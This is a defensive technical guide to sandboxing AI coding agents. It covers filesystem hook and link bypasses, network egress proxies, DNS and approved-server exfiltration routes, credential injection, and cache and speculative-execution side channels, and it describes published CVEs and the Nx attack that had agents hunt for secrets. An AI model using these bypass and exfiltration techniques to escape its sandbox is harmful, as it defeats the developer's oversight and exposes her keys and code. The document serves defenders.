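A sandbox can fail to protect a file that doesn't exist yet, even when the vendor knows the file needs protection. Claude Code's Linux sandbox made the project settings file `settings.local.json` read-only, but left `settings.json` unprotected in projects where it didn't exist, because the mount had nothing to attach to. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that sandboxed code could create the missing file and define hooks in it, which Claude Code would run with the user's rights when it next started. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

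Codex had a gap in the same place for a different reason. The security company Aikido reports that versions 0.1.0 to 0.80.0 didn't apply the read-only mounts for `.git` before turning on Landlock. If the workspace included the repository root, a command could write Git hooks. Version 0.81.0 fixed the problem.

Seatbelt can protect a path that doesn't exist yet, but a rule for one file doesn't protect the directory that contains it. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found macOS sandboxes that blocked writes to an agent's settings file but let a command replace the file's parent directory by renaming another directory into its place. The protected path then led to a file with the attacker's contents.

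Changing the capitalization of a filename could also bypass some checks in the agents' own file tools. These checks compared paths as text and treated `McP.JsOn` as different from `mcp.json`, although macOS and Windows normally open the same file for both.

Links can also cause a launcher to write rules that allow writes to the wrong files. Claude Code resolved its writable paths each time it built a sandbox. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman showed that a sandboxed command could put a link at one of those paths, so that the next command's rules allowed writes to whatever the link pointed to. A launcher should resolve the writable paths before any untrusted code runs and keep the result for the session.

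### An inventory for one repository

The developer can find most of these cases in her own project by checking which programs outside the sandbox will read each writable path. For example, she might open the parser project in an editor based on VS Code, and its test scripts might use a Python virtual environment.

| Path | Who reads it outside the sandbox | Can reading it run code? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
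| `src/`, `tests/` | Editor, compiler, her own test runs | When she runs the result | Writable; review before running outside |
| `Makefile` and build scripts | `make` in her terminal | Yes | Writable; build in the sandbox until reviewed |
| `build/` | The developer, who may start the program | Yes | Writable; delete and rebuild after review |
| `.git/` | Git in her terminal and editor | Yes, even for a status request | Read-only |
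| New repositories elsewhere in the project | Editor's Git extension | Yes | Turn off automatic detection |
| `.vscode/` | Editor | Yes, through tasks and program paths | Whole directory read-only |
| `.venv/` | Python extension | Yes, when it checks the version | Keep outside the workspace, read-only; turn off the search |
| `.claude/`, `.cursor/`, `.codex/` | Agent programs, including competing ones | Yes, through hooks and tool servers | Read-only; reserve if absent |
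| `.github/workflows/` | Build server, after a push | Yes, on another machine | Read-only unless the task concerns it |
| `README.md`, `AGENTS.md` | The agent in its next session | Not directly, but it may follow the text | Writable; review |

Some of these files have to stay writable. An agent has to edit the `Makefile` to fix some broken builds, so the control has to apply when someone runs the file. The list of files to protect also depends on the developer's tools. Installing an extension that runs a formatter from the project means adding that formatter's settings to the list.

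New repositories and virtual environments need editor settings, because no list of names can cover them. With those settings, the developer can still run Git or choose an interpreter herself, but she loses some convenience in every project.

### What each remedy would have stopped

The next table applies five remedies to the cases above. The entries are inferences from the published causes, not test results. "Until accepted" means the change does not affect host programs until the developer imports or commits it.

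| Case | Read-only masks | Masks and reserved paths | Helpers under the same policy | Whole agent in a disposable copy | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | No | No | Yes | Until accepted | Until accepted |
| Git settings elsewhere | No | No | Yes | Until accepted | Until accepted |
| Claude Code hooks in Cursor | If listed | If listed | Yes | Until accepted | Until accepted |
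| Editor task | If listed | If listed | Yes | Until accepted | Until accepted |
| Git command in Codex | No | No | Yes, if `.git` is read-only | Until accepted | Until accepted, if it covers every command |
| Missing settings file | No | Yes | Yes | Until accepted | Until accepted |
| Link followed by Claude Code | No | No | Yes | Yes | Until accepted |
| Docker socket | No | No | No | Only if the socket is out of reach | No |

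*Read-only masks* take little work to set up and are effective for files with fixed names. They must apply to the agent's file tools as well as its shell. The agent can't commit while `.git` is read-only, and it can't do legitimate tasks that involve changing masked editor settings.

*Reserving absent paths* means putting an empty, read-only file or directory wherever a dangerous one could appear. On Linux this closes the gap that led to CVE-2026-25725. But it can leave unexplained empty files in the project, and some programs report an error when a settings file is empty.

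*Running helpers under the same policy* stops the most cases because the helpers then have no more rights than the agent. Cohen recommends it for hooks. If Cursor's Python extension had run the replaced interpreter in the agent's sandbox, the interpreter could have done nothing the agent couldn't already do. But the vendor has to do most of the work, and some helpers may need extra access. A Git extension may need the developer's credentials to push a branch, and a language server may need packages outside the project. Giving those rights to the shared sandbox would give them to the agent too.

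A developer can get a similar result with *a disposable copy*. She clones the repository into a container or virtual machine, runs the entire agent there, and brings back only a patch. No program on her system opens the copy. A linked Git worktree doesn't give the same protection, because it shares settings and hooks with the main repository. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since she can't watch the changes in her usual editor and has to install the project's packages again.

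She also has to check the patch before accepting it. The patch leaves out the copy's Git settings and usually its virtual environment, but it can still contain a new editor task. A script outside the copy can reject patches that touch the protected paths in the inventory.

### Staged writes

YoloFS, a Linux filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, does something similar without a separate copy of the project. It stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files alone, while the agent's own commands read the changed versions. A host program that reads the originals therefore can't run a hook or interpreter that the agent has just written. After each command, the agent gets a list of changed files and can return to an earlier state. When the work is finished, the user commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit them, because the kernel rejects commit requests from any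 process inside the YoloFS view.

YoloFS also asks the user before a command reads a path that no rule covers. If she doesn't answer in time, it refuses.

Git offers a weaker form of review. It doesn't show changes to ignored files, which usually include the virtual environment, and an agent with write access to `.git` can alter the history. In the Codex case, comparing the files with Git started the attacker's program.

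Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command also damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the original files stayed intact in all 11, and Claude reversed the damage itself in 8. It accepted the changes in the other 3, including a setup script that replaced the project's settings with production defaults. The user could still have rejected those changes, but the experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often people would notice the damage. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and no task involved planting a file for a host program to run.

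YoloFS seems to interfere little with ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and average approval requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. In a test based on Linux kernel development, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, where it supports kernel versions 6.8 and 7.0, and it can't hold back changes that Docker or another service makes from outside the sandbox.

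A developer won't read 100,000 changed files before committing them. Most would be compiler output, which she can delete and rebuild, so her review could skip those files and start with the paths in her inventory that can cause code to run.

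## Controlling what leaves over the network

Reviewing changed files doesn't help once a command has sent a file to another machine. A leak requires both a secret that the command can read and a path out of the sandbox, so removing either would prevent it. Both are hard to remove completely, because the developer's tests have to read her source code, which may be confidential, and many builds have to download packages.

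She also can't count on revoking a stolen key in time. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published container images with decoy keys. In the first batch of 100 images, the median time before someone used the Amazon cloud key was 51 seconds, and the longest was under 15 minutes. Bots watch public registries for new images, so a key stolen from a laptop might stay unused for longer, but its owner may not know about the theft.

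Network limits also depend on file limits, because a command that can write to the shell's start-up file can add code that runs in the next terminal with full network access. Claude Code 2.1.216, released in July 2026, added a setting that turns off file isolation but keeps the network controls. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026) recommends the setting for containers and build servers whose files are already isolated. On a developer's laptop, it would leave the start-up file writable, so a command could use that file to bypass the network controls.

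### An empty network namespace

The simplest way to block network access on Linux is the `--unshare-net` option in the earlier bubblewrap command. It creates a network namespace with its own addresses and routes and only a loopback device. A test can start a web server and connect to it, but can't reach the internet, the office network or a database running on the laptop outside the sandbox. The block covers every internet protocol, and a program can't bypass it by ignoring a setting.

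Unix sockets such as Docker's must still be blocked separately, which Claude Code does with an optional seccomp filter. Such protection can go missing. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that a release in early April 2026 restored socket blocking on Linux by shipping a helper program with every build.

macOS has no network namespaces, so Seatbelt has to refuse the connections. Sandboxed commands there share the loopback device with the rest of the Mac. A profile that allows every local port would therefore let them connect to the developer's databases and build services.

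An agent's other tools may still have network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes separate domain rules for Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox. Those rules matter even if the shell has no network access, because an agent that follows a prompt injection could put part of a file into a web address and then fetch that address.

### A proxy reached through one socket

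Most builds need some network access, which an egress proxy can provide. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the launcher makes one Unix socket visible inside it. In Claude Code on Linux, this socket is the only route from the sandbox to the internet. Many programs can't use a Unix socket as a proxy, so a relay listens on a loopback port inside the sandbox and forwards their traffic to the socket. Programs get the port number from environment variables.

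The empty namespace enforces this boundary because a program inside it that ignores the variables can't connect to anything. If the launcher sets the variables but leaves the ordinary network available, a program can ignore them and connect directly.

A firewall can also redirect traffic without the program's cooperation. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how the hosting company Vercel does this for Vercel Sandbox, which runs untrusted code in microVMs. The host sends all outbound TCP connections and name lookups through a firewall that the code in the microVM can't change. This works with programs that have no proxy support, but it requires control of the host's network, which a tool started from an ordinary shell usually doesn't have.

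### One HTTPS request through the proxy

Suppose the parser's tests need a new Python package, and the proxy's allowlist includes the package registry `pypi.org`. The package manager's request goes through these steps:

1. The package manager connects to the loopback port, and the relay passes the connection to the proxy.
2. It asks the proxy, without encryption, to connect it to `pypi.org` on port 443.
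3. The proxy compares this hostname with the allowlist. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses or asks the user.
4. The proxy looks up the registry's address and opens a connection to it.
5. The package manager and the registry set up encryption (TLS) through that connection. The first message normally contains the hostname in readable form.
6. The package manager sends its encrypted request, and the proxy copies the encrypted data in both directions.

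The proxy should also check the address in step 4, because a domain's owner chooses which address it resolves to and could point an allowed name at a machine on the developer's own network. Vercel's firewall checks both the hostname and the address.

| Information | Proxy that doesn't decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname requested from the proxy | Visible | Visible |
| Server's address, amount of data, timing | Visible | Visible |
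| Hostname in the first TLS message | Usually visible | Visible |
| Hostname inside the web request | Hidden | Visible |
| Page requested; download or upload | Hidden | Visible |
| Passwords and keys in the request | Hidden | Visible |
| Contents of uploaded files | Hidden | Visible, unless the program encrypted them first |

Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the hostname that the program supplies, which may not identify the site that receives the request. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines and use the hostname inside the encrypted request to choose between them. Code in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed site to the proxy and a different one in the request, a technique called domain fronting. This works only if the hosting company accepts the mismatch, and some no longer do. Vercel gives a similar warning about its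 own allowlists.

A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also encrypts the hostname in the first TLS message. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an observer then sees only an outer name, such as the hosting company's. Firewalls that read the hostname from this message therefore get only the outer name. A proxy like Claude Code's still receives a hostname in step 2, although it can't check whether that is the real destination.

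For stronger control, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts the traffic. The proxy ends the program's encrypted connection, inspects the request, and opens a new encrypted connection to the site. The program accepts the proxy's substitute for the site's certificate only if the sandbox trusts the certificate authority that signed it. Anyone with that authority's private key could impersonate any site to the sandboxed programs, so Cloudflare (2026) creates a new authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox.

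Decrypting traffic breaks programs that accept only particular certificates, and it lets the proxy read every password that passes through it. Vercel decrypts only the connections whose rules require it.

### Allowed sites as a way out

An allowed site that accepts uploads can be used to steal files, even if the proxy decrypts the traffic. Many developers would put `github.com` on the allowlist so that the agent can fetch code. Anyone can open an account there, so code in the sandbox could upload the developer's files to an attacker's repository. If the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, the fetch and the upload both appear as connections to GitHub.

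Attackers have already used GitHub this way. In August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, an open-source build system. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* reports that the install script started AI agents already on the victims' machines and had them search for secrets. The script then put the results in public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. According to GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, the attack exposed 2,349 secrets from 1,079 repositories.

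Hiding the developer's GitHub login would have prevented the uploads to her account, but malicious code can include its own login and upload to a different account. A decrypting proxy can allow downloads from one repository and refuse everything else, but someone has to write those rules for each site.

An approved server can also forward data even if it doesn't accept ordinary uploads. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR, an AI security startup, found this problem in Vercel Sandbox in October 2026. Some servers contact another machine when they check a certificate. AIR showed that code in the sandbox could use this check to make an approved server send data to a server of the attacker's choice. Vercel's firewall detected only the permitted connection.

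The assumption that data sent to an approved server stays there proved false. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. As of 13 October there was no fix, and according to AIR, Vercel didn't yet know how to make one. A decrypting proxy that doesn't forward certificates from the sandbox would probably block this route, but this is an untested inference.

### Why name lookups need the same control

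A program normally looks up a site's address before connecting, and the lookup itself can carry data. The resolver that handles the lookup asks a name server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain therefore sees the names looked up under it, so a program can send the attacker pieces of a file by putting them in those names, without connecting to the attacker's machine.

According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50674 · Docker · Docker Sandboxes* (2026), Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, once applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded every name lookup to the host's resolver, leaving this path open. Docker has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-12039.

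Researchers at BeyondTrust found the same path in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents' code. Its "Sandbox mode" blocked general internet access but still allowed DNS lookups. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that Amazon's documentation now describes the mode as having limited network access and mentions these lookups. This correction to the documentation does not close the path.

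The single-socket design avoids the problem if the sandbox has no resolver of its own. The proxy looks up a name only after approving it, as in step 4 above. Vercel's firewall also applies its domain rules to lookups, and its strictest setting blocks all lookups.

### Two failures in Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox has failed twice because of how it handled the allowlist. The first time, it didn't restrict the network at all. The second time, the proxy was running but could approve connections to hosts that weren't on the list.

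The flaw CVE-2025-66479 affected users who had chosen the strictest setting, an empty list of allowed domains, which the documentation said would block all network access. A post titled *allowedDomains* traces the error to a check for whether the list had any entries. The software treated an empty list as if the user hadn't asked for restrictions and allowed every connection, on both Linux and macOS. A list with at least one domain worked as documented.

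SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* says the flaw was present from the sandbox's release on 20 October 2025 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.55 on 26 November. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists 0.0.16 as the fixed version of sandbox-runtime, the library that Claude Code uses. A launcher can avoid this kind of error by storing "no restrictions" as a separate setting, so that an empty or missing list always means no access.

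The flaw fixed in 2026 could have let a sandboxed program send source code and credentials to any server on the internet. The proxy's filter checked the whole hostname against the allowlist, but the operating system's resolver treated a certain invalid character as the end of the name. A crafted hostname could therefore match an allowed domain in the filter but resolve to a different host. The fix rejects hostnames with invalid characters before comparing them with the allowlist.

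The sources disagree about which version contained the fix. Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported the flaw, says it was 2.1.90. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it published the library fix on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March.

Anthropic's release notes don't confirm either account. They have no entry for 2.1.88, and the entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90, both dated 1 April, don't mention the repair. *Claude Code 2.1.87-2.1.88*, a user's guide (ytrofr, 2026), lists changes under 2.1.88 that the official notes list under 2.1.89. Version 2.1.88 therefore probably existed, which makes Anthropic's account plausible. Users can rely on 2.1.90 or later, which has the repair according to both accounts.

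Guan and Anthropic also disagree about disclosure. Guan submitted his report on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate because its team had already fixed the problem. He objects that Anthropic gave the hostname flaw no CVE number and left it out of the release notes. He also points out that the CVE for the empty-list flaw names the library, which many Claude Code users have never heard of. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) likewise describes the later flaw as silently fixed.

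Anthropic's dates explain why it treated the report as a duplicate, and the change to the library was public. But the release notes for 2.0.55 don't mention the empty-list flaw either, so a team that had tried to block all network access in October couldn't learn from them that the block hadn't worked. Installing the update protected the team's later sessions, but the team also needed to know to replace any keys the agent could read.

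### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Replacing keys is less urgent if the sandbox never held them. Agents often find credentials during normal work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that has to connect a program to an outside service and opens the project's `.env` file to learn the key's name. The real key is then in the model's context, and the agent may copy it into a test or a commit.

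Since June 2026, Claude Code has had a setting that keeps sandboxed commands from reading credential files and secret environment variables (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187*). With this setting on, the commands can't log in to anything, which is a problem if the task requires it.

A proxy can solve this by adding the key to the request, which is called credential injection. The program in the sandbox sends its request without the key or with a placeholder. The proxy decrypts the request, checks its destination and the requested action, adds the real key, and forwards it over a new encrypted connection. The key never enters the sandbox, so malicious code there cannot copy it.

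The code can still use the key while the sandbox is running. If the proxy adds a GitHub token to every request for `github.com`, the code can do anything the token permits. Vercel's rules can limit this by path and method, for instance by letting a program submit results to an address but not read anything else from the service. The service also must not include the key in its replies.

Forwarding the SSH agent's socket has the same limitation. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* summarises Docker's account of its own product, in which code in the microVM can't read the SSH key but can use it to log in through the SSH agent. Docker limits this with network rules listing the servers and ports SSH may use.

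Some credentials have to be inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that the agent's code can read the key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service, so OpenAI restricts the key to making that connection. Cloud services can also supply credentials to a sandbox automatically. In September 2026, BeyondTrust published two flaws in Amazon's AgentCore software that let crafted package names run commands in the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the commands did not break the virtual machine's isolation, but they could read temporary Amazon credentials if the user had attached an account role. BeyondTrust advises against attaching a role to code that doesn't need one. Amazon fixed both flaws by version 1.18.1.

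### The credential flaw in Docker Sandboxes

Credential injection also depends on the proxy sending the key to the right place. Docker Sandboxes keeps keys in a proxy on the host and supports third-party kits, which are packages that set up an agent. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records which domains may receive each key.

In versions from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, the proxy didn't use that record properly. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the AI service, not where the request was going. A malicious kit update could therefore specify a different destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking again, even if no code left the microVM.

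The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found it and demonstrated it with a test key. The proxy logged each connection as allowed but didn't log that it had added a key, so administrators couldn't tell from the log which keys had leaked.

Docker released the fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now sends a key only to destinations that the developer approved for it, and ignores any approval that doesn't name a destination. PCQuest advises users to update and replace any keys that may have leaked, although the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

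### Four policies for one project

The next two tables compare four network policies for the parser project, in a sandbox that hides the developer's keys but lets commands read her source code. The package mirror is a server with copies of selected packages; it accepts no uploads and forwards no requests. The domain allowlist contains `pypi.org`, its download server and `github.com`, and the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. The entries are inferences from the designs above.

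| Task | No network | Package mirror only | Domain allowlist | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests with packages already installed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start a test server and connect to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install a new package | No | If the mirror has it | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch a public repository from GitHub | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Push a branch with the developer's login | No | No | No, her keys are hidden | No, her keys are hidden |
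| Test against an outside service | No | No | If listed | Yes |

| Leak or attack | No network | Package mirror only | Domain allowlist | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command output reaches the model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer later publishes a file with a secret in it | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Upload to an attacker's account on an allowed site | No | No | Yes | Yes |
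| Another site behind an allowed hostname | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| Approved server passes data on | No | Unlikely | Possible | Yes |
| Data in name lookups | No | No | If the sandbox has its own resolver | Yes |
| Direct connection to an attacker's server | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attack on the local network | No | No | No, if the proxy checks addresses | Yes |

None of these policies addresses leaks through timing or shared caches. Apart from opening the network completely, moving from the mirror to the allowlist increases leakage more than any other step between neighbouring policies, because the allowlist restricts only which server the program names, not what that server will do. The mirror does restrict what the server will do, but someone has to run it and add packages to it.

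Allowlists also tend to grow, and Docker warns that a long one is closer to open access than it looks. Claude Code can ask the user about each new domain and remember the answer, so a domain approved for one task may stay available to later ones. An organisation can turn off these questions and block every domain outside its own list.

The developer can also change the policy during a session. Vercel suggests opening the network to install dependencies and closing it before untrusted code runs. But installing packages often runs untrusted code too. The Nx attack, for example, began in an install script, which would have run while the network was open. It's safer to download the packages with install scripts turned off, close the network, and then run the scripts and the build.

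For the failing parser test, she could allow access to the mirror during the download step and block the network for everything else. The agent doesn't need access to GitHub, because she can push the branch herself after reviewing the patch.

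## Measuring leakage through shared hardware and system state

The developer's test command still shares a processor, memory and usually a kernel with her other programs, even with the network closed and her keys hidden. Programs that share these resources affect each other's speed, and those effects can carry information.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The system can stop the program from opening the customer's other files, but the program may still pass the data it received to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

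Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and its owner can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill, in which a dishonest program could encode a few bits. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how much it computes while its owner watches the machine speed up and slow down.

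Forbidding the confined program to call any other program, including the operating system, would block all of these channels, but Lampson considered this impractical. The system therefore has to block each channel separately, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Noninterference is a more exact statement of the goal. Let *O*(*x*, *y*) be everything one party can observe, including how long things take, while it does *y* and the other party does *x*. Noninterference holds if

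*O*(*x*, *y*) = *O*(*x′*, *y*) for all *x*, *x′* and *y*.

The other party's actions must not change what the observer sees. An ordinary laptop doesn't meet this requirement, because the sandboxed tests take longer if the developer starts a large build in her own terminal.

The condition can fail in two directions. In a side channel, a sandboxed command observes information that the developer's programs leak unintentionally. In a covert channel, a sender inside the sandbox deliberately signals to a cooperating receiver outside.

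File rules help only against covert channels, since a sender can't transmit a key it can't read. A side channel may reveal the key even though the sandbox hides the file. A covert channel also needs a receiver, and if the attacker's receiver already runs with the developer's rights, it can read her files directly. Covert channels matter more between two sandboxes, for instance if one agent can read confidential code but has no network access, and another has network access but can't read the code.

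The table shows how far each mechanism blocks leakage from five sources. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Several entries are inferred from how the mechanisms work.

| Source | Namespaces | Landlock | Seatbelt | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process and machine information | Hide other processes, but little about the machine | Can refuse individual files in `/proc` | Can refuse individual values | Mostly closes it |
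| File metadata | Close it for hidden files | Doesn't close it | Closes it if the profile denies it | Closes it outside shared directories |
| Page cache | Close it for hidden files | Closes it for unreadable files | Not measured | Mostly closes it |
| Processor caches | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect by itself |
| Speculative execution | No effect | No effect | No effect | Not reliable |

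### What /proc reveals about the machine

Bubblewrap's process namespace hides the developer's other programs, but many files in `/proc` describe the whole machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how much of this information reaches code inside five sandbox products. The study ran each product with its default settings on the same server, used 28 probes in each, and counted a leak when the sandbox showed the host's own value.

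| Product | Isolation | Leaks | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker microVM | 0 | – |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 0 | – |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 1 | Processor model |
| gVisor | An ordinary program that stands in for the kernel | 2 | Total memory, BIOS product name |
| Daytona | runc container | 10 | All of the above, plus kernel version, microcode revision, interrupts and four kinds of disk information |

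The leaks differ in severity, which the counts don't measure. The disk serial numbers that leaked from Daytona identify the computer permanently, so code could recognise the same machine in a later session. The microcode revision and kernel version together indicate which processor flaws the owner has patched. The one arrakis leak comes from a default setting that its operator can change. One of Daytona's disk results changed between runs, depending on which disks the host had attached.

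The study marks the load average as hidden in all five products, which is surprising for a runc container because Linux has no namespace for it. The probes compared readings from inside and outside the container, so a single value that changed between readings could have looked like two separate values. If code in the container can read the host's load, it can receive data through the covert channel Lampson described, in which another process signals by varying that load.

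Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't test bubblewrap or Seatbelt. The bubblewrap command for the parser project doesn't mount `/sys`, which should remove three of the ten leaks (the BIOS name and the disks' models and serial numbers). The other seven would probably remain because they come from files in `/proc` that the shared kernel fills in. macOS has no `/proc`, but the build profile's `sysctl-read` rule lets commands query the kernel for similar facts, such as the processor model and memory size. The developer could limit that rule to the values her compiler needs.

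None of this information is secret in the way a key is. It mainly helps an attacker choose an exploit or link two sessions.

### File metadata and locks

Landlock allows `stat`, so a command can call it repeatedly on a visible file to learn when the developer is working on that file. Linux can also notify a program each time someone reads a particular file. *Eviction Notice*, by Neela, Juffinger and colleagues, lists these notifications among the ways to monitor another program's file use. A command that sees the real `/usr` could probably use them to learn when the developer starts a program stored there.

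File locks can carry a covert channel. In one of Lampson's examples, a program that can only read a file sends one bit at a time by holding the file open or closing it. Another program detects the difference by trying to open the file for writing, which the system refuses while the first program has it open. Landlock doesn't control the Linux lock call `flock`, so its rules wouldn't stop two sandboxes from signalling through a file that both can open. Neela and colleagues cite recent covert channels built on kernel locks and on the time files take to reach the disk.

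Separate copies of the files prevent this kind of signalling, as does a microVM without shared directories.

### The page cache

The kernel keeps recently used parts of files in memory, in 4 kB blocks called pages. This page cache is shared, so a developer and a sandboxed command that use the same library share one copy in memory. A bind mount doesn't change that, because it shows the same file at another path.

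*Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program can use the page cache to spy on others. It pushes a page of a file out of memory, then keeps checking until the page reappears, which means another program has used that part of the file. On Linux, pushing a page out took 149 milliseconds on average, so the program could detect about 6.7 events a second. That is enough to record the timing of most people's keystrokes, though not which keys they press.

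They also built a covert channel. The sender reads a page to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The kernel loads neighbouring pages in advance, so the channel uses only one page in 32. A 128 MiB file can therefore carry 1,024 bits in one message. The channel averaged 7.04 kB a second with almost no errors. It made no difference when the sender and receiver ran in separate Firejail sandboxes on Linux that blocked all network traffic and outgoing communication between processes, and gave only read access to files.

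In 2019, Linux stopped programs from using the system call behind this attack on files they can't modify. But Linux 6.5 added a call, `cachestat`, that revealed the same information. Neela and colleagues used it to transfer data at 37.7 kB a second on their main test machine and between 31.8 and 73.1 kB a second on five others. Linux restricted `cachestat` in February 2025 after they reported the problem (CVE-2025-21691).

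After that repair, a program can still check whether a page is in memory in other ways, such as timing a read. Reading a page took 0.86 microseconds from memory and 46.66 from disk. The timing version of the covert channel carried 4.3 kB a second. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks `cachestat`, but a container that timed reads of a shared library still detected another container starting a shell in all five trials.

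Neela and colleagues monitored page use to identify which of about 100 popular websites Firefox was opening, and scored 90.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. The test was easier than real spying because the browser visited only sites on the list. They also used `cachestat`, but still scored 88.1% when they timed reads instead.

The spying program needs read access to the same files as its victim. A sandbox with its own copies of compilers and libraries therefore prevents monitoring through those files, but it uses more disk space and memory. A seccomp filter can also block `posix_fadvise` requests to discard a page. The program could still push pages out by filling the memory, but a covert channel that did this carried only about 1.2 to 1.4 kB a second.

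A microVM has its own page cache, although the host may also cache the disk image. Both studies concern reading information from the cache, and neither tested macOS. Flaws that let a process write to cached pages are kernel escapes.

### Processor caches

The processor's caches work on much smaller blocks, typically 64 bytes, so they reveal memory use in more detail. A program can time its own memory accesses to learn which blocks another program has used. This is dangerous when the choice of block depends on a secret. Some implementations of the AES cipher, for example, look up table values at positions that depend on the key. Carefully written cryptographic software avoids such lookups, but Neela and colleagues consider that approach unrealistic for programs in general.

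File rules and namespaces don't prevent leakage through the processor's cache, because an ordinary memory access makes no system call. A virtual machine also uses the host's processor. Some attacks need memory that both programs share, and giving each program its own copy or using a virtual machine usually removes that sharing. Other attacks only need both programs to compete for cache space.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Novel and Existing Cache Side Channels* (2025) reports that hardware changes in Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids server processors restrict several attacks between cores to rare cases. But it also presents a new technique that works reliably between cores on these processors.

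The speed of a covert channel depends heavily on the method. Gruss and colleagues cite an earlier channel through shared memory chips that carried 74.5 kB a second with 0.4% errors, and another between processors that carried 93.25 bytes a second.

### Speculative execution

The channels above reveal which memory a program used, but speculative execution can also reveal what that memory contains. A processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the actual result is available. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but the cache has already changed. A Spectre attack trains the processor to predict wrongly, then recovers the data from the changes in the cache.

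*SoK* (2021) gives the example of a function that returns a table entry only if its number is below 100. After enough valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will succeed, so it may briefly load memory far outside the table when the function receives an invalid number. The calling program never receives the value directly, but can recover it from the cache.

Manufacturers responded by separating the predictions that user programs train from those the kernel uses. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) explains that this separation doesn't help if the kernel's own code trains the wrong prediction. In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* demonstrated attacks of this kind that leaked kernel memory at up to 17 kB a second on recent Intel processors. The paper also reports two hardware flaws (CVE-2024-28956 and CVE-2025-24495) that broke the separation itself, including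 between virtual machines and their host.

On Apple's M1, *Reverse Engineering the Apple M1 Conditional Branch Predictor for Out-of-Place Spectre Mistraining* (2025) found that the efficiency cores seem to separate user and kernel predictions, while the performance cores don't. The researchers tested this using a kernel extension they had written with a suitable weakness. The test shows that a user program can influence the kernel's predictions, but not that an attacker can read secrets from an ordinary Mac.

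*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from inside a virtual machine (CVE-2025-40300) on QEMU, the host process that provides the machine's devices. Linux protected the kernel from branch predictions that the virtual machine had trained, but it cleared them only when it switched between processes. QEMU could run right after the virtual machine without such a switch, so the predictions were still in place.

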